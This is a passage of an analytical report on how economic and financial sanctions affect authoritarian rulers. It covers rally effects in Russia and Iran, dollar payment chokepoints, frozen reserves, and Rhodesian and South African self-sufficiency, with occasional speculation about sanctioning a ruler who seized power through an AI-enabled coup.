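The two researchers also list the sanctions of early 2022 among the shocks that lowered Putin's approval. This is hard to reconcile with the polls, since the Atlantic Council's *The reluctant consensus* (2024) reports that his rating rose by double digits after the invasion, as it had in earlier wars.

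### Support online and anger in the streets

The main evidence of a rally in Iran comes from Twitter. Rezaeedaryakenari, Ghafouri and Kasap (2025), in *Who rallies round the flag?*, trained a program to judge attitudes to the government in nearly two million tweets by more than 1,000 Iranian influencers. They then looked for changes after American sanctions during Donald Trump's first presidency. When Trump left the nuclear agreement in May 2018 and brought back broad sanctions, sentiment towards the government rose by 0.14 on the researchers' scale among both conservatives and reformists, who are moderate opponents seeking change within the system. Sentiment did not change among influencers who wanted to overthrow the Islamic Republic. Before the sanctions, the gap between conservatives and this last group was about 0.7.

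The effect was fairly large for reformists, but it was a quick reaction in public posts and might have faded. An earlier version of the research, *Who Rallies Around the Flag?* (Ghafouri 2020), looked at seven confrontations, including the shooting down of an American drone and the seizure of oil tankers. Average sentiment improved in only three.

Influencers were also not the Iranians who suffered most. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Paradox of Economic Sanctions Against Non-Democratic Regimes*, Babak RezaeeDaryakenari describes household data from 1991 to 2021 showing that Iranians ate less when sanctions tightened. Poorer families replaced red meat with bread, while richer families, who were more likely to be close to the state, were barely affected. Poorer people did protest after sanctions returned in 2018, but opposition figures inside Iran did not join them.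 He attributes this to brutal repression and the rally among activists and politicians.

A country can therefore have more unrest and a safer government at the same time. *International Sanctions and Internal Conflict* (Farzanegan and Gutmann, 2025) used newspaper coverage to measure how heavily Iran was sanctioned in each quarter from 2001 to 2020, and compared this with experts' ratings of political risk. An unexpected tightening raised the risk of civil disorder and terrorism but lowered the risk of civil war or a coup. This differs from Langer's finding that sanctions may encourage coups. However, the ratings combine coups with civil war, and they reflect what experts feared, which may not match what happened.

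Some people respond to sanctions by leaving. Farzanegan and Gutmann cite research by Gutmann, Langer and Neuenkirch (2024), who found that sanctions increase emigration, particularly from countries that restrict political expression. Their departure removes some of the people most likely to protest. A ruler could also lose engineers and other skilled staff, who usually find it easiest to move.

Hardship can still bring large crowds into the streets. United Nations sanctions on Iran returned in September 2025, and protests over the economy broke out three months later, though sanctions were only one cause of its economic trouble. A rights group counted 2,615 people killed in the crackdown and 18,470 arrested over 18 days, figures that ABC News (2026) reported but could not verify. What such protests achieve depends heavily on whether the security forces keep shooting at protesters.

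### Which rulers gain from sanctions

Rulers in Russia and Iran may find it unusually easy to rally support under sanctions. *Claims to legitimacy count* (Grauvogel and Von Soest, 2014) compared authoritarian regimes under sanctions between 1990 and 2011 using fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis, which scores how fully each case fits a description and then identifies combinations of conditions that go with an outcome. Sanctions strengthened rulers who had strong claims to legitimacy and few economic or social ties to the countries imposing the sanctions. Such rulers could make resistance to the sanctions part of their case for staying in power.

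The method identifies combinations but does not measure the size of the effect. It also compares regimes without surveying their citizens, so the rally is an interpretation of why those regimes lasted. The result still makes sense, because an Iranian leader can appeal to a revolution against foreign domination, while people with relatives, customers or colleagues in the sanctioning countries have other sources of information and more to lose.

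Someone who had just seized power in a rich democracy would probably lack both advantages, because they would have a weak claim to office and the country would have close ties to the states most likely to impose sanctions. An elected president who kept power unlawfully would be better placed, because millions of supporters might already believe that the president's opponents were the ones breaking the rules.

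### Whether people answer truthfully

A Russian who tells a stranger at the door that he opposes Putin takes a risk. Pollsters can reduce that risk with a list experiment, in which nobody has to reveal an opinion on any single statement. Half of the respondents, chosen at random, see a few harmless statements and say how many they agree with, but not which ones. The other half see the same list with a sensitive statement added, such as "I support the war".

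Suppose people agree with an average of 1.8 statements in the first group and 2.4 in the second. The difference of 0.6 means that about 60% agree with the sensitive statement. If 70% say they agree when interviewers ask directly, about 10% of respondents are probably hiding their views.

This protection makes the estimate much less precise. With 2,000 respondents, a direct question has a margin of error of about two percentage points. A list experiment of that size could easily have a margin of nine points, almost as large as the gap in this example. It also doesn't protect people who agree with every statement on the list, because their count reveals that they agree with the sensitive one. Some people also miscount, or answer carelessly because the task is odd. *Revealed and Concealed Repression* (2025) notes that ordinary questions may work better than list experiments in some settings.

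Studies disagree about how many Russians hide their views on the war. Progressive Hub's *Polls Say Russians Support Putin's War. Experiment Says Many Hide Real Views* reports that researchers who ran an online list experiment on the invasion concluded that many people were concealing their opinions. Snegovaya and McGlynn, reviewing the studies since 2022, think hidden opposition adds a few percentage points at most. Even if they are too confident, concealment would have to be far greater than that to turn 73% support for continuing the war into a minority.

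Fear distorts comparisons less than it distorts totals. In Frye's experiments, frightened people were equally likely to hear each version, so fear would bias the result only if the reminder itself made them more cautious. Fraud is a separate problem for Russian election results, in which vote shares cluster suspiciously around round figures such as 75%. But fraud would explain the extra votes in regions that lost trade only if officials had increased their cheating most in those regions, and Gold and colleagues found no sign of that. The Iranian tweets are probably the most vulnerable to distortion by fear, because influencers inside the country post in public and may choose friendlier words when a foreign crisis makes the police more nervous.

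Even a survey that gets sincere answers cannot establish whether support for a ruler will last. People may sincerely support a ruler because censorship has kept them from knowing how bad things are or how many of their neighbors are angry, and their support could drop quickly when they find out.

### Officials who lose their foreign accounts

Asset freezes and travel bans are meant to turn insiders against the ruler. In January 2026 the United States sanctioned Iranian officials over the killing of protesters. According to ARY News' *US imposes sanctions on Iran over crackdown on protesters*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Iran's leaders of wiring stolen money abroad and told them there was "still time, if you choose to join us". TribLive reported that the sanctions were largely symbolic because many of the officials kept no money in American institutions.

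A simple calculation shows why such an offer may fail. Let *B* be what an official gains by staying loyal, *D* what the official would gain by defecting, and *S* the cost of the personal sanctions. If there is a chance *q* that a defector would have the sanctions lifted, defecting is worth more than staying when

*D* + *q* × *S* > *B*.

An official with no foreign assets has a small *S*. An official who expects to stay on the list whatever happens has a *q* of zero, so the sanctions add no reason to defect, however much they hurt. They may even discourage defection, because someone who can no longer travel to a house in London has a less attractive life outside the regime (a smaller *D*) and needs the ruler's protection more. Officials who have taken part in killings also expect to face trial if the regime falls.

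The Iranian data offer weak evidence that sanctions unite officials and their allies. In 2019 the United States sanctioned Javad Zarif, the foreign minister who had negotiated the nuclear agreement. Sentiment towards the government rose by 0.13 among the reformist influencers, many of whom had backed his diplomacy, and fell slightly among those who wanted to overthrow the regime. When Washington listed the Revolutionary Guards as a terrorist organisation, it was conservatives who became more favourable to the government. Sanctions on a person or a force therefore seem to have rallied the political camp closest to the target. But these data cover influencers on Twitter, and an official who privately wants a way out is unlikely to say so there.

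Iran's politicians did not visibly unite or become more divided when UN sanctions returned in September 2025. *Sanctions response betrays Tehran's entrenched divides, policy drift* (Turani, 2025) described hardliners celebrating and reformists calling for more diplomacy, much as they had before. The Gambian ministers who abandoned Yahya Jammeh are a better example of defection, but they had an elected successor to join, which raised their *D*, and foreign troops were approaching, which lowered their *B*.

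### Public anger and private exits after an AI-enabled coup

Russians in Frye's experiments reacted more to the reason for the sanctions than to the sanctions themselves. If that holds elsewhere, sanctions should rally fewer people around a ruler who stole an election than around one who made a popular annexation, and foreign governments would benefit from repeatedly reminding people why they imposed the sanctions. This is a guess, because no one in these studies was reacting to a coup.

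Public anger would matter less to a ruler with automated forces. But any commanders and engineers the ruler still needed would be more likely to defect if foreign governments made an early, credible promise to release their assets and let them settle abroad. Sanctions that hurt the whole population would give them little reason to defect, and might make it easier for the ruler to call defectors traitors.

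## Trade and payment records of countries cut off from finance

Few Russians say that sanctions have seriously hurt their families, and trade records help to explain why. In 2022, Western governments froze nearly half of Russia's reserves and cut off many of its banks. By 2023, Russia was importing almost as much as before the war. Most of the replacement goods came from, or through, countries that had not joined the sanctions.

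### One dollar payment

Suppose a company in Istanbul buys machine parts from a company in Seoul for $1 million. No American takes part in the sale, but the two companies have agreed on a price in dollars. The payment goes like this:

1. The buyer asks its bank in Istanbul to pay, and the bank takes $1 million from the buyer's account.
2. The Istanbul bank sends an instruction over SWIFT to its correspondent bank in New York, where it keeps a dollar account.
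3. The New York bank checks the names in the instruction against sanctions lists and takes $1 million out of the Istanbul bank's account.
4. If the seller's bank in Seoul keeps its dollars at a different American bank, the two American banks settle with each other through a clearing house or the Federal Reserve.
5. The second American bank adds $1 million to the Seoul bank's account, and the Seoul bank pays the seller.

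SWIFT carries only messages, while the dollars themselves stay in the American banking system. A bank that loses access to SWIFT can therefore still send instructions by other means, such as telephone or another messaging network. These are slower and more prone to error, and the receiving bank has to agree to use them.

Losing the account in New York is more serious, because the Istanbul bank then has no dollars to send. The American government can forbid American banks to hold the account or handle any payment that names a particular person. The buyer and seller could switch to euros, but European banks would then handle the payment and European governments could stop it. South Korea's government could also forbid the sale, or forbid Korean banks to accept the money.

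Banks often block payments to sanctioned countries without a government having to intervene. A correspondent bank earns very little on a single payment and risks a huge fine if the payment breaks the rules. The French bank BNP Paribas paid $8.9 billion in 2014 for handling transactions for countries under American sanctions. A cautious bank may therefore refuse even legal business with a sanctioned country, including payments for food and medicine.

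### Watching and excluding

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, explain why much of the world's business passes through a few hubs. Networks tend to grow unevenly. For example, a bank choosing its first foreign correspondent gains most from one that many other banks already use, and its choice makes that correspondent more attractive to the next bank. States with legal authority over the resulting hubs gain power over everyone else who uses them.

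A state that controls financial hubs can monitor the payments that pass through them, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury demanded records from SWIFT to trace terrorists' money. SWIFT records almost 30 million transactions a day, according to NSI's *Weaponized Interdependence*, a summary of a talk by Newman. The state can also cut others off from the hubs, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. A bank that loses its correspondent bank in New York gains little by moving to a smaller one elsewhere, because the smaller bank also needs a dollar account in New York.

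Financial exclusion has limits. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines the advantage as one an actor has over others in a "contained system". A country that can leave the network, or find partners outside it, escapes some of the pressure. The state that hosts the network's hub also loses business, and eventually power, if it drives too many users away.

The location of an AI-enabled coup would strongly affect the new ruler's financial leverage. Someone who seized power in Washington would control the most important financial hub and could cut foreign banks off from it. European governments could respond by expelling American banks from SWIFT, which is subject to Belgian and EU law. But European banks borrow and lend heavily in dollars, so they would have reason to lobby against a confrontation. Someone who seized power in a country without such a hub would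 have much less leverage over other countries.

### How much income sanctions cost

In *Economic Sanctions*, the main survey of the economic evidence, Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024) draw on a database of 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023. They conclude that sanctions do large and often lasting damage to the countries they target, though the damage varies widely. The countries imposing sanctions usually suffer only small, short-lived losses. Sanctions by many states do significantly more harm than sanctions by one.

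The economic effect of sanctions is hard to reduce to a single number because sanctioned countries are often already in trouble. To account for this, Gutmann, Neuenkirch and Neumeier (2021), in *The Economic Effects of International Sanctions*, compare them with countries that were only threatened with sanctions, which are more likely to have similar problems. They also find no sign of decline in the three years before sanctions began.

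In their results, income per person fell by an average of 2.8% over the first two years of sanctions. Most of the damage came from financial sanctions and from sanctions the United States imposed without allies, and the damage was greater during the Cold War. The estimate is sensitive to the details of the method. An earlier version of the same study found a 4% fall, according to FREE Policy Briefs' *The Effects of Sanctions* (2022). Threatened countries are also an imperfect comparison. A threat can scare off investors, which would make the measured loss too small. But countries that went on to face sanctions may have been worse off in ways the data miss, which would make the measured loss too large.

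Other methods give much larger estimates of the losses. Neuenkirch and Neumeier (2014), in *The Impact of UN and US Economic Sanctions on GDP Growth*, estimated that UN sanctions reduce income per person by about 25% over ten years, and American sanctions by about 13% over seven. Part of the gap comes from the longer period. Estimates also depend on which sanctions a study includes. About 80% of the sanctions in force between pairs of countries in 2023 did not restrict trade, and complete trade bans have become extremely rare. An average that includes travel bans on a few officials will understate the economic damage to a country that loses most of its access to foreign banks.

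Iran is a better guide for such a country. Spruk (2026), in *Confrontation with the West and Long-Run Economic and Institutional Outcomes*, built a "synthetic" Iran, a weighted average of countries whose output had closely followed Iran's from 1996 to 2006. From 2007 to 2024, the real Iran's output averaged about 24% less than the synthetic one's, and its income per person averaged about 15% less. By 2024 the gaps had grown to roughly 36% and 20%.

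The figure for income per person is probably more reliable than the one for total output. Jordan makes up 31% of the synthetic Iran used for total output, and its population nearly doubled over the period, partly because of refugees from Syria, which would have raised its output for reasons unrelated to Iran. Few of the comparison countries depend on oil as heavily as Iran does, so the fall in oil prices in 2014 probably also explains some of the gap. Spruk is also measuring the whole confrontation over Iran's nuclear programme, including the fear of war, and dates its start to several years before the harshest sanctions. Models that count only lost trade estimate that sanctions cost Iran around 4% of income per person.

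Hostile relations may cause much of the damage that researchers attribute to sanctions. Fan (2026), in *Measuring Geopolitical Alignment and Economic Growth*, used a language model to compile 373,020 diplomatic events, then scored each country's relations with 24 major nations from them. A lasting improvement about as large as the deterioration in Russia's relations between 2005 and 2015 was followed by about 10% higher income per person after 25 years. After Fan controlled for overall relations, sanctions had no distinguishable effect of their own. The score already counts sanctions as hostile events, so this result does not show that they are harmless. But it suggests that a usurper whom other governments distrusted would lose investment and trade even if those governments never agreed on formal sanctions.

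Lifting sanctions does not quickly undo the harm. Gutmann, Neuenkirch and Neumeier found no recovery in the first three years after sanctions ended. *International Sanctions and Corruption* (Gutmann, Langer and Neuenkirch, 2025) cites research showing that government health spending also rises only slightly after sanctions end, compared with how much it was cut under them. Foreign suppliers may have found other customers, and investors may expect the sanctions to return. A ruler who knows this has less reason to make concessions in exchange for lifting sanctions, because the gain would be slow and uncertain.

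### Russia's frozen reserves

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the EU and the G7 countries froze about €260 billion of the Russian central bank's assets. About €210 billion of this is in the EU, mostly at Euroclear, a Brussels company that holds securities for banks and governments, according to Xinhua's *Most frozen assets returned to Russia* (2026).

The rouble lost about a third of its value within two weeks. The central bank doubled its interest rate to 20%, limited withdrawals of foreign currency, and made exporters sell most of their foreign earnings for roubles. By June the rouble was stronger than before the invasion.

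Russia could manage without the frozen reserves because it was still earning so much abroad. A country needs reserves mainly when its foreign income falls short of its foreign bills. Europe kept buying Russian oil and gas for most of 2022, at very high prices, while Russia's imports fell. Russia earned about $230 billion more abroad that year than it spent, offsetting roughly three-quarters of the frozen sum. A government that imported more than it exported would have struggled to pay its foreign bills much sooner.

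The freeze has lasted, but confiscating the assets has proved difficult. As Russia's bonds at Euroclear matured, they became cash that Euroclear could not pay out, and the EU sent most of the profits from that cash to Ukraine. In December 2025 EU leaders dropped a plan to lend Ukraine the cash itself. Belgium feared that it would be liable if a court later ordered the money returned. The EU instead made the freeze open-ended, so a single member state could no longer end it by refusing to renew it.

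Russia's central bank sued Euroclear in Moscow that month for 18.2 trillion roubles, about $230 billion, and has also challenged the freeze in EU courts. A Moscow judgment is of little use in Brussels, but Russia could enforce it against Euroclear's and its clients' property in Russia, and might try to do so in friendly countries. In August 2026 EU foreign ministers again raised the possibility of seizing the assets. They accepted in their letter that no member state should bear undue financial risk, according to Blackburn (2026), in *EU foreign ministers renew prospect of Russian asset seizure*.

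In November Elvira Nabiullina, the head of Russia's central bank, said that private Russian investors had recovered most of their assets frozen abroad. Many of them had exchanged bonds held abroad for substitutes that Russian companies issued at home. The central bank's reserves are still frozen.

### Russia's banks and imports

The EU made SWIFT disconnect seven Russian banks in March 2022 and Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, in June. It left out Gazprombank at first because European customers used it to pay for gas. By July 2025, EU bans covered about 45 Russian banks. Because the EU added banks in stages, Russian companies had years to move their business to banks that could still make payments.

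Even so, Russia's imports in the spring of 2022 were roughly 40% lower than a year earlier, because Western companies and shipping lines had left and few people knew which payments would go through. Imports then recovered. According to Russian customs, goods imports were about $290 billion in 2021, $255 billion in 2022 and $285 billion in 2023.

After 2021, Russia bought less from the EU and more from China. EU exports to Russia fell from €89 billion in 2021 to €38 billion in 2023, a loss of about $64 billion at the exchange rates of those years. China's exports to Russia rose from $68 billion to $111 billion in the same period, an increase worth about two-thirds of the EU's loss. Chinese cars went from a small share of the Russian market to more than half. Some Western goods still reached Russia through other countries. EU exports to Kyrgyzstan, a small country in a customs union with Russia,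 rose about tenfold in two years, far more than its own people could have needed.

Russia's exports moved in the same direction. In their survey, Felbermayr and colleagues cite an estimate that China and India bought about 75% of Russia's crude oil exports in early 2023, up from 26% in 2021. Both countries bought the oil at a discount. Felbermayr and colleagues also cite research suggesting that easier trade with China, India and Turkey may have more than made up for Russia's lost trade with the West. That seems too optimistic for Russia's economy as a whole, because the result comes from a trade model that leaves out Western investment and know-how. Replacement goods of the same value may also be of lower quality.

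Russia's growth figures are also inconclusive. Output fell only slightly in 2022 and grew by around 4% in each of the next two years, but much of that growth came from making weapons, which count as output even though firing them adds nothing to anyone's income.

Third countries do not always replace the trade a target loses to sanctions. Felbermayr and colleagues report that, across many cases, sanctions on average reduce a target's trade with third countries, even after counting the trade that shifts to them from the sanctioning states. For Cuba, this loss was larger than the direct cost of the American sanctions. Companies in third countries fear losing the American market, or access to dollars, more than they value a sanctioned customer.

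In December 2023 Washington tried to create the same fear by threatening to punish foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's military industry. Banks in China, Turkey and the Gulf began to delay or refuse Russian payments, and Turkey's exports to Russia fell by about a fifth in 2024. China's exports to Russia no longer grew quickly, but they did not collapse. Such a threat works on a bank that needs dollars more than it needs Russian customers. Nearly every large bank does, but China has smaller ones that do hardly any business in dollars.

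### Iran and the banks that serve it

Iran lost access to Western finance earlier and more completely. In March 2012 SWIFT disconnected about 30 Iranian banks under a new EU rule. The EU stopped buying Iranian oil that July, and Iran's oil exports roughly halved. Most of the banks reconnected in 2016, after Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme.

When Donald Trump left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018, European governments wanted trade to continue. SWIFT disconnected many Iranian banks again anyway, because the United States had threatened to punish it. France, Germany and Britain, three of the world's largest economies, then set up a company called INSTEX to let European and Iranian firms trade without sending money through the usual channels. It completed one transaction, for medical supplies, and closed in 2023. Companies in the three countries would not risk their business in America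 to trade with Iran.

China was more useful to Iran because its smaller refineries bought Iranian oil at a discount. By 2024 Iran was again exporting around 1.5 million barrels a day, about nine-tenths of it to China. But much of the money stayed in foreign accounts, and Iran could spend it only on approved goods or on imports from the buyer's country.

South Korea held about $6 billion that it owed Iran for oil. The United States let the money move to Qatar in September 2023 as part of a deal to free five imprisoned Americans. According to *Humanitarian Channel in Qatar to Administer $6 Billion in Funds*, a summary by the law firm Katten, American law had never frozen the money. It sat in a restricted account in Seoul, and after the transfer to Qatar, Iran could use it only for food, farm goods, medicine and medical devices. Even that access ended after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October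 2023, according to The Jerusalem Post.

Iran's frozen money became an issue again after the United States and Iran went to war in early 2026. The two governments signed a memorandum on 17 June, and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said it had lifted sanctions on oil and petrochemicals, according to JNS's *Iran says Doha to unfreeze $6 billion of its assets*. Iran announced a deal to release $12 billion, but Washington had not confirmed it when The National's *Iran says agreement reached with US to release $12 billion* (2026) appeared on 23 June. Six days later, Pezeshkian said Qatar would release $6 billion of the $12 billion it held. American officials replied that no money had been released, and Qatar did not acknowledge a transfer, according to the Associated Press's *Iran's president says $6B in frozen assets in Qatar to be released* (2026).

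By late August the United States was increasing the pressure on Iran again. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced "Operation Economic Outcast", a campaign to make Iran's remaining trading partners stop trading with it. The United States first acted against an Egyptian bank's operations in the United Arab Emirates, as ABC News' *US issues sanctions on Turkish bank* (2026) reported. On 4 September it sanctioned Golden Global, a Turkish bank that the Treasury accused of helping Iran move oil revenue from China to Turkey and turn it into cash and gold.

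Neither bank was important to the world economy. China buys most of Iran's oil, and Amiri and Wilks (2026), in *US issues sanctions on Turkish bank*, reported that the effort to make countries such as China and India cut their ties with Iran had "fallen flat". Threats of an "economic D-Day" had turned into warnings and negotiations. Bessent said he wanted to avoid upending the global financial system. A large Chinese bank has so many dealings with American banks that cutting it off from them could set off a crisis in New York. A third country with bigger banks can therefore give a sanctioned ruler more help, and stopping those banks does more harm to the United States.

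### Other currencies, gold and digital money

A sanctioned government can avoid dollars by taking payment in other currencies. Russian officials say that more than nine-tenths of trade with China is now in roubles and yuan, which no American bank has to handle. But China restricts the movement of money across its borders, so yuan are useful mainly for buying Chinese goods. Rupees were even less useful to Russia, because India sold Russia far less than it bought. By 2023 Russia had billions of dollars' worth of rupees and little to spend them on.

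China's clearing system for yuan payments, CIPS, handled about 175 trillion yuan in 2024, or roughly $100 billion each working day. The main private clearing house for dollars in New York handles nearly $2 trillion a day, about twenty times as much. Many banks that use CIPS still send their instructions over SWIFT, where others can see them. CIPS is big enough to handle all of Russia's trade with China many times over, but it cannot yet replace the dollar for trade among other countries. The dollar is on one side of almost 90% of currency trades worldwide.

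Gold has the advantage that a government can keep it at home. Russia's central bank has roughly 2,300 tonnes, all of it in Russia. At the price used to value Venezuela's London gold in November, it would be worth about $270 billion, almost as much as the reserves Russia lost. But gold is slow and expensive to move, and the G7 countries have banned imports of newly exported Russian gold, so Russia would have to accept a lower price for large sales. Gold is more useful as savings than for paying thousands of suppliers every day.

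Digital currencies move quickly but have not solved the problem either. Most of the digital currency that people send abroad is in stablecoins, tokens that a company promises to exchange for dollars. The largest issuer keeps much of its backing in American government debt and freezes tokens when American authorities ask it to. Central banks in China, the Gulf and elsewhere have built a shared platform for digital versions of their own currencies. By late 2025 it had carried about $55 billion in total, less than the New York clearing house handles in an hour.

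All of these substitutes cost more than an ordinary dollar payment. Russian importers have reported paying intermediaries several percent of a transaction's value and sometimes waiting weeks for the payment to go through. For a country that imports $285 billion of goods a year, an extra 5% on every payment would add about $14 billion a year. A government with large oil exports can bear that burden for years.

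A country cut off from finance can build its own payment software more easily than it can get foreign banks to use it. Russia built its own card network after 2014, so Russians' cards kept working at home when Visa and Mastercard left in March 2022, though most stopped working abroad. Russia also has its own alternative to SWIFT, but few foreign banks have joined, and the United States has threatened those that do. Very capable AI could write a payment system quickly and run it cheaply, but it could not make foreign banks accept the payments.

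### Foreign sellers or home production

By 2023, Russia's total imports had returned to within about 2% of their earlier dollar value. They would have stayed low if Russian factories had replaced most of the lost European goods. Judging roughly from these figures, suppliers in other countries replaced nearly all of the lost imports by value, and domestic production replaced very little.

That calculation does not account for price increases between 2021 and 2023 or for payments to intermediaries, both of which meant that Russian buyers got fewer goods for the same number of dollars. It also leaves out differences between industries. Some grew because foreign competitors had left, but others, such as carmaking, depended on foreign parts. Russia's output of passenger cars fell by about two-thirds in 2022, and for a time its largest carmaker sold cars without airbags.

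Iran has had longer to adjust and has probably replaced more imports with domestic production. Felbermayr and colleagues cite an estimate that trade sanctions raised Iran's production by up to 30% in some branches of farming. But wheat is easier to produce than aircraft engines, and Iran has still depended on China to buy its oil. Neither country's record is close to being evidence that a modern economy can do without foreigners.

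These records suggest that the most valuable foreign partner for a ruler who seized power with AI is a large economy that stays out of the sanctions. Russia produces about 2% of the world's output, and China, with about eight times as much, could supply most of what Russia needed. The United States produces about a quarter. If its allies and China all refused to trade with a usurper there, the remaining countries could not make up the difference. The allies and China might not all refuse, because many of their exporters depend on American customers and their banks depend on dollars. Some might also fear what the ruler's AI systems could do to them. But a government that feared becoming the next target might refuse to sell the ruler anything that would strengthen those systems, even at a high price.

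## Historical attempts at self-sufficiency under sanctions

Russia replaced most of the goods it lost by finding new sellers. Rhodesia, apartheid South Africa, Nazi Germany and North Korea tried much harder to produce at home the goods that other countries refused, or might one day refuse, to sell them. Of these four, only Rhodesia went without recognition from any state, but the other three still help show which imports a government can learn to do without.

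### Rhodesia's new factories

Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, was a British colony where about 220,000 white people ruled more than four million Africans. On 11 November 1965 its prime minister, Ian Smith, declared independence to prevent majority rule. Britain froze Rhodesian assets in London and stopped buying its tobacco. The United Nations Security Council made some sanctions binding on all members in December 1966 and extended them to nearly all trade in May 1968.

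Smith's government held out for longer than the few weeks that the British prime minister, Harold Wilson, had expected. His expectation was reasonable, because exports made up about 40% of Rhodesia's national income, and tobacco was the largest export. Mlambo (2005) explains how the government did it in *Prelude to the 1979 Lancaster House Constitutional Conference on Rhodesia*. Britain had threatened sanctions a year in advance, so Smith's government waited until farmers had sold the tobacco crop, stockpiled petrol and other goods, and moved more than half of its foreign reserves out of Britain's reach. It then stopped repaying more than £160 million in loans that Britain had guaranteed. Rhodesia had been paying more to Britain each year than it received, so cutting financial ties saved it money.

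Smith also had two friendly neighbours, South Africa and Portuguese-ruled Mozambique, which ignored the sanctions, let oil through and helped sell Rhodesian goods as their own. The Royal Navy patrolled off the Mozambican port of Beira to stop oil deliveries, but tankers used other ports.

Rhodesia's exports fell by 39% in 1966, and both of its car-assembly plants closed. The government then issued import licences only for goods that nobody made locally, and used exchange controls to stop companies from sending their profits abroad. Much of the trapped money paid for new factories and houses. Manufacturing output rose by 88% between 1965 and 1975. In March 1970, the CIA's *The Republic of Rhodesia* already offered explanations for "the failure of four years of sanctions".

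The growth rate of the whole economy is less certain. Bond (1993), in *The Rise and Fall of the Rhodesian Economy, 1965-79*, gives an average of 9.5% a year from 1966 to 1974, and Mlambo gives 8% from 1967 to 1974. A paper from the Cato Institute (1985), an American think tank, cites 6% from 1965 to 1974. Over nine years, an economy growing at 6% a year expands by 69%, while one growing at 9.5% more than doubles. The 6% figure is probably the best guide because it allows for inflation and starts before the 1966 slump. Income per person rose much more slowly because the population was growing by more than 3% a year.

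Rhodesia's industrial growth came more from larger domestic sales than from replacing imports. Bond reports a calculation by the economist Roger Riddell that attributes 61% of manufacturing growth between 1964 and 1978 to larger sales to Rhodesian customers, 30% to local goods replacing imports, and 9% to exports. Import replacement mattered most in textiles, where it produced more than half of the growth.

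Rhodesia also started with idle factories. Companies had built them in the 1950s to supply the federation it formed with what are now Zambia and Malawi, and that federation broke up in 1963. In 1962 manufacturers were using less than 60% of their capacity, so they could raise output for several years without buying many new machines.

The number of different products made in Rhodesia rose from 1,059 in 1967 to 3,837 in 1970, but this overstates the country's progress, because the new products included fifteen kinds of shampoo and ten kinds of pet food. The share of manufacturers' inputs that came directly from abroad fell only from 42% to 35% in a decade. Rhodesia continued to import much of its paper, chemicals and transport equipment, and its attempts to make its own medicines failed.

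In the early 1970s, Rhodesia bought equipment from an Austrian company for $63 million to double its steel capacity. Swiss and Austrian banks helped finance the deal, and a South African company acted as the borrower to hide the real buyer. Hoogvelt and Child (1973) argued that the blockade had forced Rhodesia to replace imports, and that this succeeded because the blockade was imperfect. The steel deal supports their argument. Sanctions kept out enough foreign goods to protect local manufacturers but let in the machines they needed.

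### War and the loss of Mozambique

The boom ended in the mid-1970s. Manufacturing output fell by 27% between 1974 and 1978, and income per person was about a fifth lower in 1978 than in 1975.

The effect of sanctions on Rhodesia cannot be measured separately because too much went wrong at once. African nationalist guerrillas stepped up their war against the government from late 1972, which took workers from their jobs and money from industry. Oil became far more expensive in 1973, and Rhodesia paid extra to the middlemen who smuggled it in. Fuel rose from 7.5% of the import bill in 1965 to 23% in 1978. Mozambique became independent in 1975, closed its border with Rhodesia the next year and gave the guerrillas bases.

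Mlambo thinks the delayed effects of sanctions were also serious, especially the lack of foreign capital, new machinery and spare parts for machines that were wearing out. Bond thinks these shortages mattered less. He points out that manufacturers invested heavily from 1974 to 1976, so they must have been able to get the most important foreign equipment. He thinks they built more capacity than the market could use, because most Rhodesians were Black and earned too little to buy much. His evidence is good for those years but doesn't rule out a shortage of spare parts afterwards. Eddie Cross, a Rhodesian official, estimated that income per person in 1979 would have been 42% higher without sanctions, but his estimate probably includes some damage caused by the war.

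Rhodesia had survived eleven years of sanctions with South Africa's help, and once Mozambique closed its border, it depended on South Africa for its route to the sea. South Africa wanted a settlement and held back supplies. Within months, Smith gave way on the central issue, announcing in September 1976 that he accepted majority rule within two years. He fought on for three more years in the hope of better terms, then agreed to British-supervised elections at the end of 1979.

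### South African petrol from coal

South Africa's white minority government faced arms and oil embargoes long before the broader sanctions of the 1980s. The country had plenty of coal but almost no oil, so a state company, Sasol, made petrol from coal using the German Fischer–Tropsch process. Sasol heated coal with steam and oxygen to produce carbon monoxide and hydrogen, then used a catalyst to combine these gases into liquid fuels and waxes.

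Knowing the chemistry was only a small part of making oil from coal in South Africa. *Between 'Artificial Economics' and the 'Discipline of the Market'* (Sparks, 2016) traces the project through company and government archives. A South African mining company bought rights to the process in 1936 but could not get enough government support to build a plant. The government set up Sasol in 1950, and the plant opened in 1954 with many foreigners in its top technical jobs. The plant had severe technical problems until the end of the decade.

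Sasol's fuel also cost more than imported petrol whenever oil was cheap. The government taxed motorists to support Sasol, put tariffs on imported fuel and made foreign oil companies sell Sasol's petrol at their filling stations. Sasol's first managing director, Etienne Rousseau, wrote that one had to think of the project in terms of "artificial economics". In 1960 he advised the government to buy and store cheap foreign oil rather than build a second plant. The government ordered the second plant only after oil prices soared in 1973, and a third after the Iranian revolution of 1979 cut off its main source of oil.

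Sparks puts the share of South Africa's petrol made from coal at about 30%. After sanctions ended, the country was making 195,000 of the 450,000 barrels of liquid fuel it used each day, or 43%, including output from a plant that used natural gas, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Synthetic fuels aiding South Africa to advance its world energy role*. More than half a century after buying the rights, South Africa was still supplying less than half of its own needs. Traders willing to break the embargo sold it the rest at a premium. In 1986 President P. W. Botha said that South Africa had paid 22 billion rand more for oil between 1973 and 1984 than it otherwise would have.

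### Guns but not jet engines

South Africa made few weapons in 1960. It began buying manufacturing licences from Western companies before the United Nations called for a voluntary arms embargo in 1963, and continued until the embargo became compulsory in 1977. According to *South Africa*, a CIA report on how the country evaded the embargo, it put more effort into acquiring foreign technology and production methods than into buying finished weapons.

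By the late 1980s, South Africa was virtually self-sufficient in small arms and ammunition and made two of the best howitzers in the world, according to the CIA's *South Africa’s Defense Industry* (1989). The country's arms exports brought in nearly $1 billion in 1987. But most of its weapons were copies or adaptations of foreign designs, and the more complex a weapon was, the more foreign help it needed.

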